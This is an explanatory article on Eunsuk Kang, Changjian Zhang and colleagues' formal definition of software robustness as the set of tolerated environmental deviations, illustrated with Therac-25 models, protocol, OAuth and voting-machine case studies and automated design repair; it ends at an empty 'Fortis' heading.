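# Eunsuk Kang's behavioral notion of robustness: which environmental deviations a software design tolerates

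## Software's assumptions about its environment

In software engineering, robustness is usually defined loosely, as a system's ability to keep working acceptably when conditions differ from those its designers expected. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines it strictly, as the largest set of deviations from expected environmental behavior under which a software design still satisfies a stated property. Eunsuk Kang, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has since pursued the idea with Changjian Zhang, David Garlan and others.

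The definition builds on Jackson (1997), *The meaning of requirements*, which separated the machine, which developers build, from the environment, which they take as given. A lift controller is a machine; the shaft, motor, doors and passengers are its environment. The two meet only at shared events, such as the motor being switched on. What the customer wants usually lies beyond that interface, such as the car arriving at the right floor. The developer therefore has to rely on facts about the environment, for instance that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor runs upwards. Jackson wrote this dependence as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement R follows from the environment facts E and the machine's specification S. The framework grew out of joint work with Pamela Zave, whose *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* traces it from a first paper in 1992 to a condensed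 reference model in 2000. In Kang's formal papers, the relation becomes M ∥ E ⊨ P, meaning that the machine M, running together with its environment E, satisfies the desired property P.

If E, the set of assumptions about the environment, is false, a machine can meet its specification and still fail. CMU's *Design for Robustness* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of Lufthansa flight 2904, which ran off a runway in 1993. The requirement was that reverse thrust should work exactly when the plane is on the ground. The software allowed it exactly when the wheels were turning, on the assumption that the two conditions coincide. The wheels did not turn on the wet runway, so the software overrode the pilot's attempt to use reverse thrust.

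In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, Kang asks what happens to the requirement when the environment changes from E to E′. A distracted infusion pump operator may skip a step or perform two steps in the wrong order, which can endanger the patient. Network latency may rise some milliseconds above its expected average and reduce the throughput of an application that depends on it. Attackers can also change the environment. Many implementations of OAuth, a protocol that lets people log in to one site with their account at another, relied on the user's browser to share a secret token only with trusted parties, and a standard browser attack breaks that assumption. Civil engineers routinely calculate how a structure will bear loads beyond the norm, but Kang finds no comparable general method in software, only separate traditions for particular kinds of fault.

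### Behavior as states and steps

Zhang and colleagues compare E with E′ by modelling both as labelled transition systems (LTSs). An LTS is a set of states, one of them initial, connected by steps labelled with action names. A trace is a finite sequence of observable actions starting from the initial state, and the behavior of the LTS is the set of all its traces. Internal steps are labelled τ and do not appear in traces.

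One example is a badly designed microwave oven with two states, door closed and door open. The actions *open* and *close* move it between them, and *start* is possible in both. Its expected user has three states and repeats the actions *open*, *close* and *start* in that order. Parallel composition, the ∥ in the formula above, runs the oven and user together. An action in both their vocabularies happens only when both can take it; all other actions interleave freely. The oven and user share all three actions, so the composed system produces only ⟨open, close, start, open, …⟩, although the oven alone would accept many other sequences.

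A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite trace is enough to violate it. For example, the oven must never start with the door open. Such a property P can be written as an LTS that contains only the acceptable traces. In this example, P has the oven's two states, with *start* missing from the open one. A system satisfies P if each of its traces is also a trace of P once we delete the actions that P does not mention. A tool can check this by adding an error state to P, directing every forbidden action there, and searching for a way to reach it.

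The expected user cannot bring the oven to the error state. A user who forgets to close the door can, by producing the trace ⟨open, start⟩. That trace is a deviation, a sequence outside the expected behavior of E. An oven with no *start* step in its open state would tolerate it, because the composed system could not take the second step. In *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs*, a thesis proposal that Kang and Garlan supervised, Zhang (2024) limits deviations to new sequences of known actions. The analysis does not cover events missing from the model of E or the probability of a deviation.

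### The radiation therapy machine

The main example in the 2020 paper is a simplified machine similar to the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987.

The modeled machine offers two treatments, an electron beam and an X-ray beam. The X-ray mode uses roughly 100 times the current and needs a spreader in the beam's path to weaken it. Three LTSs in parallel make up M: the treatment interface, where the operator presses keys; the beam setter, which puts the beam into one mode or the other; and the spreader, which is either in place or out of place. The environment is the operator. The expected task is short: press X for X-ray or E for electrons, press Enter to confirm, press B to fire. (Inside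 a trace, the letter E always means this key.)

The safety property is G(BeamDelivered ∧ OutOfPlace ⇒ EbeamMode), where G means "at every moment". If the machine delivers a beam while the spreader is out of place, the beam setter must be in electron mode. A setter that is still switching modes does not count as in electron mode, so firing then with the spreader out of place violates the property.

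With the expected operator, the machine satisfies the property. Now suppose the operator presses X by mistake, goes back with the Up key, and corrects the choice. The trace is ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩:

| Key | Interface | Beam setter | Spreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | waits for confirmation of X-ray | X-ray mode | in place |
| Up | returns to editing | X-ray mode | in place |
| E | waits for confirmation of electron beam | starts switching to electron mode | out of place |
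| Enter | ready to fire | switching, or finished | out of place |
| B | beam delivered | possibly still switching | out of place |

The fault is a race between two actions. The setter completes its switch with an internal action, Set, and the design does not force Set to come before B. The patient receives the intended treatment if Set comes first, but receives the X-ray beam with nothing to weaken it if B does. The model has no clock, so both orders are possible, and the search for the error state finds the one in which B comes first.

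The same keystrokes preceded the real accidents. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" where she meant "e", moved the cursor up to correct it, pressed return several times and then pressed B. The prescription was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 in under a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, a second patient received a fatal overdose from the same sequence. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist and the operator then found that the overdose occurred only when the operator edited quickly. The bending magnets took about 8 seconds to set, and the software could miss a correction made within that time.

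The model is therefore a simplification: its beam setter is slow but eventually completes the switch, while the real data-entry routine never registered the change of mode, even as another routine moved the turntable to the position for electrons. Leveson and Turner also describe the manufacturer's repair, which included a new variable that marked data entry as unfinished whenever the cursor was away from the command line. Zhang and colleagues' redesign similarly adds a state, BeamReady, to the interface, so that the operator can fire only after the setter has completed the switch. The five keystrokes above then end safely. The researchers made this change by hand; automatic redesign came in later work.

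The Therac-25 is a disputed example of a failed environmental assumption. Jackson cites it as a case of "relatively straightforward programming errors", in contrast to failures that come from misjudging the environment. Kang counts it among the failures in which software could not cope with operator error. Evidence from the older Therac-20, which contained the same bug, favors Kang's reading. At the University of Chicago, students training on a Therac-20 repeatedly blew fuses and tripped breakers with their unorthodox editing, but independent protective circuits kept the beam off, so patients were not in danger. The Therac-20's design thus tolerated an operator error that the Therac-25's did not, even though both machines had the same faulty code. Leveson and Turner likewise thought the coding error less important than a design that relied on software for safety.

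### What ordinary verification leaves out

A model checker searches all the states of a model for violations. Given M, E and P, it confirms that the original therapy machine is safe when the operator behaves as expected. This result is correct but of little help, because the accident began when an operator did something unexpected.

The designer can instead check M alone, with every key allowed in any order that the interface permits. This exposes the fatal trace, but M passes only if it is safe in every environment, and few useful systems are. Kang says that an autonomous vehicle should withstand sensor failures and extreme weather, but that nobody can realistically expect it to cope with a driver who is trying to hit it. Each protective mechanism also adds cost and complexity. So after a redesign the checker will often return a new counterexample with a different mistake, and the designer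 still does not know whether the redesign eliminated the old one.

Neither check identifies the mistakes that do no harm. Zhang gives the trace ⟨X, B⟩, in which the operator forgets to press Enter. The interface does not accept B while it is waiting for confirmation, so no beam fires. A designer would want to know that, particularly before simplifying the interface. Testing has a related weakness. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, and fault injection, which introduces faults on purpose, are good at finding failures, but when they find none, the design may be robust or there may have been too few tests.

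Kang and co-authors therefore look for all the deviations under which M still satisfies P. They represent these deviations as a set of traces, Δ. In *Robustness Analysis for Secure Software Design*, Kang adapts the idea to security, where the result is the set of strongest attackers that a design can withstand.

### A set or a number

Other fields had studied robustness long before. Designers of distributed systems expect nodes to crash and messages to be delayed, and they use fault-tolerant protocols such as Paxos and Raft to handle these faults. Zhang and colleagues object that this tradition does not extend to software whose environment can go wrong in other ways, such as when a therapist makes a mistake.

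Control engineers call a system robust if small deviations in its input cause only small deviations in its output. This definition suits systems that change continuously, but a single keystroke can move software into an entirely different state. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, add that robust control deals mainly with errors in the internal parameters of a system's model, whereas their paper studies corrupted inputs.

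Several groups nevertheless applied the control engineers' idea to discrete systems by assigning numbers to deviations. Roderick Bloem and colleagues required the ratio of the amount of incorrect output to the amount of incorrect input to be small. *A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) assumes that a disturbance can push a system at most a distance γ from the state it should be in, and computes strategies with the best possible bound on the consequences. *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2013) requires that bounded disturbances have bounded effects and that the effects of an occasional disturbance fade over time.

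Henzinger and colleagues defined robustness using a condition from mathematical analysis. A machine T is K-robust if d(T(s), T(t)) ≤ K · d(s, t) for any two inputs s and t a finite distance apart, which means that the outputs differ by at most K times as much as the inputs. One of their example machines turns *aaaa* into *aaaa* and *baaa* into *bbbb*, so changing one position in the input changes all four in the output. With longer words, the same single change alters more of the output, so no constant K satisfies the condition for all inputs.

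All these definitions need a measure of distance or cost, and it is hard to choose a sensible one for human error. The fatal trace ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩ and the same trace with X and E swapped, ⟨E, Up, X, Enter, B⟩, each add two keystrokes to a normal treatment. In the second, the spreader is back in place when the beam fires, so even the original design satisfies the overdose property. Any limit on stray keystrokes that excludes the first trace also excludes the second. The set Δ contains the second but omits the first, so a designer can see what to repair.

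Zhang and colleagues regard numerical measures of robustness as complementary to sets of tolerated deviations. Numbers can rank any two designs, whereas two sets may each contain deviations that the other lacks, which leaves neither design more robust. A numerical measure can also be quick to verify. In *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems*, Tabuada reports a check that runs in polynomial time when finite automata describe both the system and the costs, although Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide K-robustness for every transducer. Numbers can also express partial failure and recovery. In Kang's definition the property either holds or fails, so a deviation that causes a brief error does not count as tolerated, even if the machine recovers.

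## Robustness as the set of tolerated deviations

In the 2020 definition, a deviation is a trace made up of actions that the machine and its environment share. Zhang and colleagues call M robust against a set of traces δ if three conditions hold:

- M permits every trace in δ.
- No trace in δ belongs to the expected behavior of E.
- M ∥ E′ ⊨ P for every environment E′ whose behavior consists of E's traces together with those in δ.

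The robustness of M, written Δ(M, E, P), is the largest such set.

A largest set exists because a single trace is enough to violate a safety property. Suppose M is safe when we add either δ₁ or δ₂ alone to E. If adding both made M unsafe, some finite trace would violate the property, and that trace would already belong to one of the two environments we know to be safe. The union of δ₁ and δ₂ is therefore also tolerated, and the union of all tolerated sets is Δ. The argument assumes that each environment is prefix-closed, meaning that it contains every prefix of each of its traces. The behavior of any LTS is prefix-closed, and so is the union of two prefix-closed sets.

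The first condition excludes mistakes that the machine does not accept, such as ⟨X, B⟩ on the therapy machine, so Δ contains only the mistakes that the machine accepts without violating the required property.

### Computing the set

The computation starts with the weakest assumption W, the most permissive environment in which M still satisfies P. Zhang and colleagues build W with a method that Dimitra Giannakopoulou and colleagues published in 2002:

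1. Compose M with the version of P that has an error state. Turn every action that M does not share with E into an internal step, τ.
2. Treat every state from which internal steps alone can reach the error state as an error too. No environment can prevent the violation from there.
3. Make the LTS deterministic by merging all the states that M might be in after the same shared actions. A merged state is an error if any of its members is.
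4. Remove the error state and all transitions into it. The remaining LTS is W.

If Step 2 eliminates the initial state, M violates P in every environment (*Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component*, 2017). Otherwise, Δ consists of the traces of W that are not traces of E.

The therapy machine shows why step 3 is necessary. After ⟨X, Up, E, Enter⟩, the operator cannot tell whether the beam setter has finished switching. Step 3 merges the two possibilities. Pressing B is safe in one but dangerous in the other, so B now leads to the error state, and step 4 removes that transition. W therefore permits the first four keystrokes but not B after them.

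### From infinitely many traces to a few

Δ is often infinite, as in a small example from Zhang and colleagues where E has three states. Action *a* leads from state 0 to state 1, and *b* from 1 to 2. In state 2, *b* can repeat any number of times, and *c* leads back to 0. The weakest assumption also permits *c* in state 1 and *a* in state 2.

They first cut each trace off right after its first unexpected action, so that ⟨a, c⟩ stands for ⟨a, c, a, b, …⟩, ⟨a, c, a, c, …⟩ and every other tolerated trace that starts the same way. Infinitely many shortened traces remain, because *b* can repeat any number of times before the deviation. They then group the shortened traces by the state in which the deviation occurs and the action that causes it. Both ⟨a, b, a⟩ and ⟨a, b, b, b, a⟩ deviate in state 2 with *a*, so they belong to one class, represented by the shorter trace. All of Δ reduces to ⟨a,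 c⟩ and ⟨a, b, a⟩. The number of classes is always finite, since the models have finitely many states and actions.

A representative marks the start of a tolerated deviation, but some continuations may still be unsafe. On the original therapy machine, ⟨X, Up⟩ is in Δ because no beam has fired yet, but the fatal trace begins with the same two keystrokes. A designer who read the representatives as a list of harmless mistakes would wrongly conclude that the operator can safely press Up to go back.

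Representatives also contain only shared actions, so they do not show what went wrong inside the environment. To find an explanation, the tool needs a second model of the environment that includes faults as internal events, which an analyst can write by hand or adapt from another field. The tool then searches for the shortest trace of the fault model that produces the representative, allowing faults only just before the last action. In the example, either f1 alone or f3 followed by f4 can lead to the unexpected *c*, so the tool returns the shorter trace, ⟨a, f1, c⟩.

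### Two network protocols

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on two protocols that carry messages from a sender to a receiver. The environment is the channel, which is assumed to deliver every message and acknowledgement exactly once and intact. Each message and acknowledgement carries a bit, 0 or 1. In the naive protocol, the sender sends a message, waits for any acknowledgement and moves on. In the Alternating Bit Protocol (ABP), the sender repeats a message with bit 0 until an acknowledgement with bit 0 arrives, then sends the next message with bit 1, so the receiver can tell a new message from a repeat. The property P requires inputs at the sender and outputs at the receiver to alternate.

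The naive protocol, a model with 20 states, produced 4 classes of deviation in 0.13 seconds. ABP, with 30 states, produced 107 in 1.3 seconds. A fault model covering loss, duplication and bit corruption explained all 4 classes for the naive protocol and 99 of the 107 for ABP:

| Fault in ABP's channel | Classes affecting messages | Classes affecting acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 23 | 22 |
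| Duplication | 18 | 14 |
| Bit corruption | 8 | 8 |
| Duplication and corruption | 4 | 2 |

These counts do not measure how robust a protocol is. The same fault forms a new class at each point where it can occur, and losing a message with bit 0 counts separately from losing one with bit 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes are too fine and suggest merging those that differ only in parameters like the bit value.

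All 4 classes for the naive protocol involved bit corruption, for example ⟨send[0], rec[1]⟩. The researchers were surprised because they had expected the protocol to tolerate no deviations. They traced the result to the property P, which requires inputs and outputs to alternate but does not require the received bit to match the sent one. The tool had correctly reported the tolerance, which existed because P was too weak. Only a person reading the traces could notice that weakness.

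The 8 unexplained classes for ABP pointed to a gap in the fault model. In these traces, the sender receives an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent, as could happen if a malicious channel forged one. Zhang and colleagues report that ABP's tolerance of this was previously unknown. But ABP does not tolerate every forged acknowledgement. If one with the right bit arrives before the receiver has output the message, the sender accepts a new input too early and P fails.

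Zhang and colleagues conclude that ABP is more robust than the naive protocol against both duplication and loss. The duplication result follows from P, because a duplicated message can make the naive receiver produce a second output without a new input. However, if the channel loses a message, the naive sender waits forever, which is useless but does not violate P. Loss appears in ABP's Δ only because ABP resends messages, producing traces such as ⟨send[0], send[0]⟩ that never occur with a perfect channel.

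P would capture ABP's advantage here only if it required every message to arrive eventually. That is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually, and the 2020 definition covers only safety properties. Zhang and colleagues planned an extension in which the environment can also deviate by failing to do something expected.

### Comparing two therapy machines

The tool compares two designs by looking for traces that one design's weakest assumption permits and the other's does not. Each representative trace now continues up to the first action that only one of the designs tolerates, which avoids the difficulty with ⟨X, Up⟩.

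For the therapy machine, the tool took just under a second to find three classes of deviation that only the redesign tolerates. One is the fatal trace ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩. The tool found no deviations that only the original design tolerates, so the redesign is strictly more robust. The fault model came from research on human error, which distinguishes omission, repetition, and commission (performing an activity under the wrong conditions). The tool explained the fatal trace by one commission error, the unexpected press of Up.

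The researchers also compared the original machine's robustness under two properties. P forbids an X-ray beam while the spreader is out of place. The stronger P′ also forbids an electron beam while the spreader is in place, which would give the patient too small a dose. The tool found one class of deviations that the machine tolerates under P but not under P′, with the representative ⟨E, Up, X, Enter, B⟩. If the operator presses B before the setter has switched to X-ray mode, an electron beam passes through the spreader. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving robustness for the most critical requirements.

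### Deviations as added transitions

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues redefined a deviation as a set of transitions added to E. Each transition connects two existing states of E by an existing action, so a designer can draw a deviation as extra arrows on the diagram of expected behavior. Removed transitions need no analysis, because removing behavior from the environment cannot cause a safety property to be violated.

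Under this definition, merging two safe deviations can produce an unsafe one, because together they can create traces that neither creates alone. In the paper's running example, E performs *a*, which leads from state 1 to state 2, and then *b*, which leads to state 3. The machine blocks *b*, and P allows *a* to happen at most twice. Adding an *a*-transition from 2 to 3 is safe, because *a* can then happen only twice. Adding one from 3 to 2 is also safe, because the environment never reaches state 3 while the machine blocks *b*. With both transitions, the environment can move back and forth between 2 and 3, so *a* can happen any number of times, which violates P.

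Δ therefore becomes a collection of maximal safe sets, which Meira-Góes and colleagues call the safety envelope. Every safe deviation is contained in at least one of these sets, and no set contains another. Leaving aside the *b*-transitions, all of which are harmless here, the example has three:

- 1→3 and 2→3
- 1→3 and 3→2
- 3→1, 3→2 and 3→3

Adding any other *a*-transition to one of these sets would allow a third *a*. Under the 2020 definition, Δ for the same example is a single set containing one trace, ⟨a, a⟩.

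The 2023 version shows where in the environment's routine a deviation can safely occur, but it depends more heavily on how the modeler constructs E. Two LTSs with the same traces but different states will have different envelopes but the same 2020 Δ. Added transitions also cannot represent a deviation that requires extra memory, such as a user who makes a certain mistake once and never again. Meira-Góes and colleagues leave both additional states and liveness to future work. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) adopts the 2023 definition with little change.

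Some added transitions describe events that cannot happen or do not interest the designer, so an environmental constraint excludes them. This constraint is a second safety property, which the deviated environment must satisfy without relying on the machine. In the Therac-25 study, the constraint allows the operator to fire the beam at most once.

### Finding the envelope

Even the small example lacks 16 of its 18 possible transitions, so checking every set of missing transitions would mean checking 65,536 sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead turn the search into a controller synthesis problem, in which an algorithm builds a component that keeps a system out of bad states.

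The algorithm adds every possible transition to E at once and composes the result with M and P. An imaginary controller can disable any added transition but none of E's original ones, and it has to keep the composed system away from the error state. Each way of doing so corresponds to a safe deviation. To find them all, the algorithm goes through the subsets of the states from which the controller can avoid the error. For each subset, it deletes the added transitions that would lead outside the subset and records what is left. At the end, it discards every deviation contained in another. If there is an environmental constraint, the algorithm first finds the largest environments that satisfy it, then runs the search within each.

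The worst-case running time is still exponential in the product of the sizes of E, M and P, but a shortcut that skips subsets of unconnected states made the method practical. On a laptop, the algorithm finished each case study in under five seconds with this shortcut and exceeded the five-minute limit on all of them without it.

### The Therac-25, the Therac-20 and other case studies

The main case study compares models of two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-25 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 has protective hardware that the Therac-25 lacks. In the model, this hardware prevents an X-ray beam from firing until the turntable has rotated the flattener into place to reduce the beam's intensity. Both machines pass ordinary verification with the expected operator, but the Therac-20 is strictly more robust. It tolerates an operator who selects electrons, goes back with Up and changes to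 X-rays, while none of the Therac-25's maximal sets allows this sequence. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the Therac-25's software to block all keystrokes from the "beam ready" message until the turntable has finished rotating, which made the model exactly as robust as the Therac-20. Computing robustness took 4.9 seconds for the original Therac-25, 0.9 for the repaired version and 0.6 for the Therac-20.

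This model contradicts the one from 2020. In the 2020 model, the beam setter is slow and the spreader moves immediately, so the dangerous correction is from X-rays to electrons, as in the Tyler accident. In the 2023 model, the turntable is slow, and the dangerous correction is from electrons to X-rays. The sequence E, Up, X, Enter, B is therefore safe from overdose in the 2020 model of the Therac-25 but not in the 2023 model. Each analysis is correct for its own model, but the two models cannot both be right about the real machine, and computing Δ cannot determine which one is.

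The other studies mostly exposed weaknesses:

- **Infusion pump.** The pump must not administer medicine after a power failure. It tolerates three kinds of early change to its settings and being turned off too soon, but no deviation in which someone unexpectedly unplugs it. This was the largest model, with 105 machine states, and took 1.9 seconds.
- **Oyster card.** Passengers on British public transport should not tap in with one card and out with another. The modeled system tolerates no deviations at all.
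- **Voting machine.** In a real election fraud, officials changed the votes of people who had left the booth without confirming. The researchers compared a property that forbids officials to select, vote or confirm with a weaker one that forbids them only to confirm. They were surprised to find the machine equally robust under both. The reason is that an official who is able to confirm can also select and vote. Requiring a password for confirmation would give the machine a separate defense at that step.

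### The strongest tolerated attackers

For security, Kang describes deviations by what an attacker can do. Each attacker has roles it can play and data it knows at the start. One attacker is at least as powerful as another if it has all the other's roles and data. Two attackers may each have something the other lacks, so Δ is again a collection of attackers rather than a single strongest one.

Kang applied this notion of robustness to OAuth 2.0. An authorization server gives the user a code, the user passes it to the application (the client), and the client exchanges it for an access token. The requirement is that the token represents the user who started the session. Otherwise an attacker could trick the client into linking the victim's token to the attacker's account.

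The analysis starts with a list of restrictions that leave the attacker with no roles and no data. A solver confirms that no attack is possible and returns a minimal subset of the restrictions that is enough to rule attacks out. Lifting the others gives one of the strongest attackers the design tolerates. For OAuth 2.0, the three remaining restrictions were that the attacker cannot impersonate the client, cannot impersonate the server and does not know the victim's password. The protocol therefore tolerates an attacker who poses as a user, even if that attacker knows the victim's authorization code. The computation took about 27 seconds.

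The older OAuth 1.0 also tolerates an attacker who impersonates a client. Its client gets a request token from the server at the start and knows which token to expect back, whereas the client in OAuth 2.0 relies on the user to deliver the right code. Both protocols aim to meet the same requirement, so comparing their requirements alone would not reveal this difference.

Kang (2023) later presented the wider method to security specialists in *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, reporting that the largest model had about 19,000 states and that robustness analysis took less than two seconds. The OAuth analysis covers the protocol's high-level design and ignores the cost of an attack. An attack that exploits a bug in a particular implementation, for example, falls outside the model and therefore outside Δ. Kang thinks modeling every detail relevant to security is probably infeasible,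 and recommends using the analysis alongside testing and code analysis.

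## Changing a design so that it tolerates more

When the analysis shows that a machine fails under some deviation, the designer has to change the machine. Zhang, Garlan and Kang did this by hand in 2020. *Robustification of Behavioral Designs against Environmental Deviations* (Zhang, Saluja and colleagues, 2023) automated this step, called robustification. Given a machine M that satisfies P in the expected environment E but not in E′, which is E with a deviation δ added, the task is to find a new machine M′ such that M′ ∥ E′ ⊨ P. In this paper, a deviation can add states and events to E as well as transitions.

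The main example is the iVotronic, the voting machine in the Kentucky election fraud mentioned above, which ended in convictions. A voter enters the booth, types a password, selects a candidate, presses *vote*, presses *confirm* and leaves. Before confirming, the voter can press *back* to return to an earlier screen. A possibly corrupt election official can enter the booth whenever it is empty but does not know the password. P requires the machine to record the candidate each voter selected. If voters behave as expected, P holds, because the official never finds an unfinished session.

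The deviation is one extra transition, in which the voter leaves without confirming. The official can then enter, press *back* twice, select someone else, press *vote* and confirm.

Zhang and colleagues compare two repairs. One removes *back* from the interface. The official can then only confirm the voter's own choice, but voters can no longer correct mistakes. The other keeps *back* and adds a sensor, such as an ID scanner, so that the machine can detect when an official enters or leaves and disable *confirm* if the official changes the vote. This repair preserves more of the original design but needs new hardware.

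### Repair as a control problem

The method comes from supervisory control theory, which deals with systems that move in discrete steps. A supervisory controller watches a system, called the plant, and disables some of its events so that a property holds. The designer specifies which events the controller can observe and which of those it can also disable. The repair then takes three steps:

1. Compose M with E′. The result, G = M ∥ E′, is the plant, which can violate P.
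2. Synthesize a controller S such that S ∥ G ⊨ P. The algorithm looks for a minimally restrictive controller, which disables only the steps that would eventually lead to a violation.
3. Compose S with M. The new machine is M′ = S ∥ M.

The new machine satisfies P in E′ because parallel composition is associative, so S ∥ (M ∥ E′) behaves exactly like (S ∥ M) ∥ E′.

How much behavior the controller can preserve depends on what it can observe. Suppose it observes only button presses on the voting machine. After ⟨password, select, vote⟩, a press of *back* could come from a voter who wants to change their vote or from an official, and the controller must respond the same way to both. If it also observes the official entering, the two cases produce different traces, and it can restrict the official without restricting the voter.

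A controller can only disable events already in the models. Kang has suggested two other remedies for the voting machine, a timeout and a request for a PIN after *confirm*. The method could not produce either, since both require the machine to do something new.

### Excluding useless repairs

A machine that does nothing satisfies any safety property. Disabling *confirm* for everybody, for example, would prevent the fraud but also stop legitimate voters from confirming their votes. The designer can exclude such repairs with a progress property, which requires that the system can eventually perform a chosen event, here *confirm*, whatever path it takes.

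Removing *back* does not disable *confirm*, so the designer needs another way to object to that repair. Zhang and colleagues let the designer list preferred behaviors, which are traces of the original system that the new one should keep, such as ⟨select, back⟩. The search may drop some of these behaviors.

A redesign may give up some behavior to save money. A controller that can observe and disable more events can preserve more behavior, so if costs were ignored, the best design would use every available sensor and lock. Zhang and colleagues assign costs to events and ignore how many states and transitions change, because a small change to the diagram can be expensive in practice, for instance if another company built the interface. In the voting study, observing people enter and leave has a moderate cost, while controlling their entry is costly because it requires an enclosed booth with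 a door operated by the machine.

The designer does not have to choose the numbers. Preferred behaviors are minor, important or essential, and events are cheap, moderate or costly, corresponding to priorities 1, 2 and 3. Free events have priority 0. The tool computes the weight of priority i as

W(i) = 1 + W(0)·|H₀| + … + W(i−1)·|Hᵢ₋₁|, with W(0) = 0,

where |Hₖ| is the number of behaviors and events with priority k. With three items at priority 1, two at priority 2 and one at priority 3, the weights are:

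- W(1) = 1
- W(2) = 1 + 3·1 = 4
- W(3) = 1 + 3·1 + 2·4 = 12

The five items below the top one have a combined weight of 11, so the top one outweighs all five together. The designer doesn't have to invent numbers under this scheme, but no collection of important behaviors can outweigh a single essential one.

Preferred behaviors add to a design's value, and the events the design uses add to its cost. The tool looks for Pareto-optimal designs, which no other design beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

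### Three search algorithms

NaivePareto first synthesizes a controller that can use every event on the designer's list. This controller preserves as many preferred behaviors as any controller can. For each subset of those behaviors, the algorithm then tries every combination of events to find the lowest-cost one that still works. Each attempt requires a new synthesis, which is an NP-hard problem.

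SmartPareto finds Pareto-optimal designs with fewer attempts. It drops any event that costs more than all the events the first controller used put together. It tries removing higher-cost events first. When a combination of events fails, it skips every subset of that combination, because a controller with fewer events cannot do better.

LocalSearch does not guarantee an optimal solution. It removes one event at a time, starting with the highest cost, until removing any remaining event would break the design. If events a, b and c have the same cost, it may remove c and stop at {a, b}, although c alone would have been enough.

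Zhang and colleagues ran all three with a limit of ten minutes. Voting-2 to Voting-4 have more voters than Voting-1, and Pump-2 has a second line for dispensing medicine:

| Model | States in M ∥ E′ | NaivePareto | SmartPareto | LocalSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting-1 | 12 | 25.24 s | 3.68 s | 0.54 s |
| Voting-2 | 25 | timeout | 9.23 s | 1.14 s |
| Voting-3 | 32 | timeout | 31.04 s | 4.69 s |
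| Voting-4 | 39 | timeout | 6 min 4 s | 28.31 s |
| Therapy | 21 | 0.98 s | 1.02 s | 0.56 s |
| Pump-1 | 104 | 1 min 4 s | 4.85 s | 1.47 s |
| Pump-2 | 760 | timeout | timeout | 12.47 s |

The running time depends on the number of syntheses and the size of the model. On Voting-1, NaivePareto needed 2,576 syntheses, SmartPareto 195 and LocalSearch 9. On the therapy machine, NaivePareto and SmartPareto both needed 32. Each synthesis takes longer as the model grows. LocalSearch's 20 syntheses on Voting-4 took longer than NaivePareto's 2,576 on Voting-1.

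Zhang and colleagues consider LocalSearch's designs good enough in practice. LocalSearch found a Pareto-optimal design for Voting-1, the therapy machine and Pump-1. In the larger voting models, however, its designs observe more events than SmartPareto's, with the difference rising from one to two to three as the models grow. Pump-2 has no optimal design for comparison because neither of the other algorithms finished.

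### The repairs

For Voting-1, SmartPareto returned 16 Pareto-optimal designs. One is the repair described above, which observes the official entering and leaving and disables *confirm* after the official changes the vote. The study specified only one preferred behavior, that a voter can select, go back, select again, vote and confirm. A design either keeps this behavior or does not, so the 16 designs can have at most two combinations of value and cost. Most of them therefore tie, and the designer has to choose among those on other grounds.

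For the therapy machine, the deviation was that the operator chooses X-rays by mistake and corrects the choice with Up. Zhang and colleagues rated it essential that operators can correct the mode before pressing Enter, and important that they can do so afterwards by pressing Up twice. SmartPareto found two designs. One disables B while the machine is in X-ray mode with the spreader out of place, and enables it again once the controller observes Set, the action that completes the switch. This is close to the redesign the researchers made by hand in 2020. The other design disables Enter instead of B.

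The infusion pump has a battery that takes over when someone unplugs the cable. If the battery then runs out unnoticed, the modeled pump continues dispensing after the power fails. Under the only Pareto-optimal repair, the pump stops dispensing when it is unplugged and can dispense again after someone has plugged it in and the battery has charged. This satisfies the property, but a pump that stops whenever it is unplugged gains little from its battery. The two preferred behaviors were completing a normal treatment and resuming after a power failure. Neither included continuing treatment on battery power, so preserving that behavior was not a goal of the search.

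### Comparison with OASIS and plain supervisory control

Zhang and colleagues compared LocalSearch with plain supervisory control, which has no preferred behaviors or costs, and with OASIS. Tun and colleagues published OASIS in 2020 to protect security-critical systems from users who depart from their expected behavior. It also synthesizes controllers, but it first makes an abstract version of the machine, which lets it reorder the machine's actions.

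| Model | Plain control | OASIS | LocalSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting-1 | no solution | solution, but loses preferred behavior | keeps all preferred behavior |
| Voting-2 to 4 | no solution | no solution | keeps all preferred behavior |
| Therapy | keeps all preferred behavior | keeps all preferred behavior | keeps all preferred behavior |
| Pump-1 and 2 | no solution | solution, but loses preferred behavior | keeps all preferred behavior |

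The comparison favors LocalSearch, partly because plain control and OASIS could observe and disable only the machine's own events, while LocalSearch could also use events in the environment. Its designs did observe environmental events in the voting and pump models. Its therapy design needed none, and all three methods succeeded on that model. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of extra sensors than for the search algorithm.

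No OASIS tool was publicly available, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own implementation. They also tested a stronger voting property than Tun and colleagues, who had required only that the official not change the vote. It is puzzling that plain control failed on Voting-1, since removing *back* affects only a machine event and was supposed to be a valid repair.

Zhang and colleagues say they meant to show only that their method suits developers who care about preserved behavior and cost, not that it is superior. OASIS can also find designs that theirs cannot, because it reorders actions. Some of these designs are odd. In one pump design, the machine starts dispensing after it has been turned off. They suggest combining the two approaches.

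### Fortis

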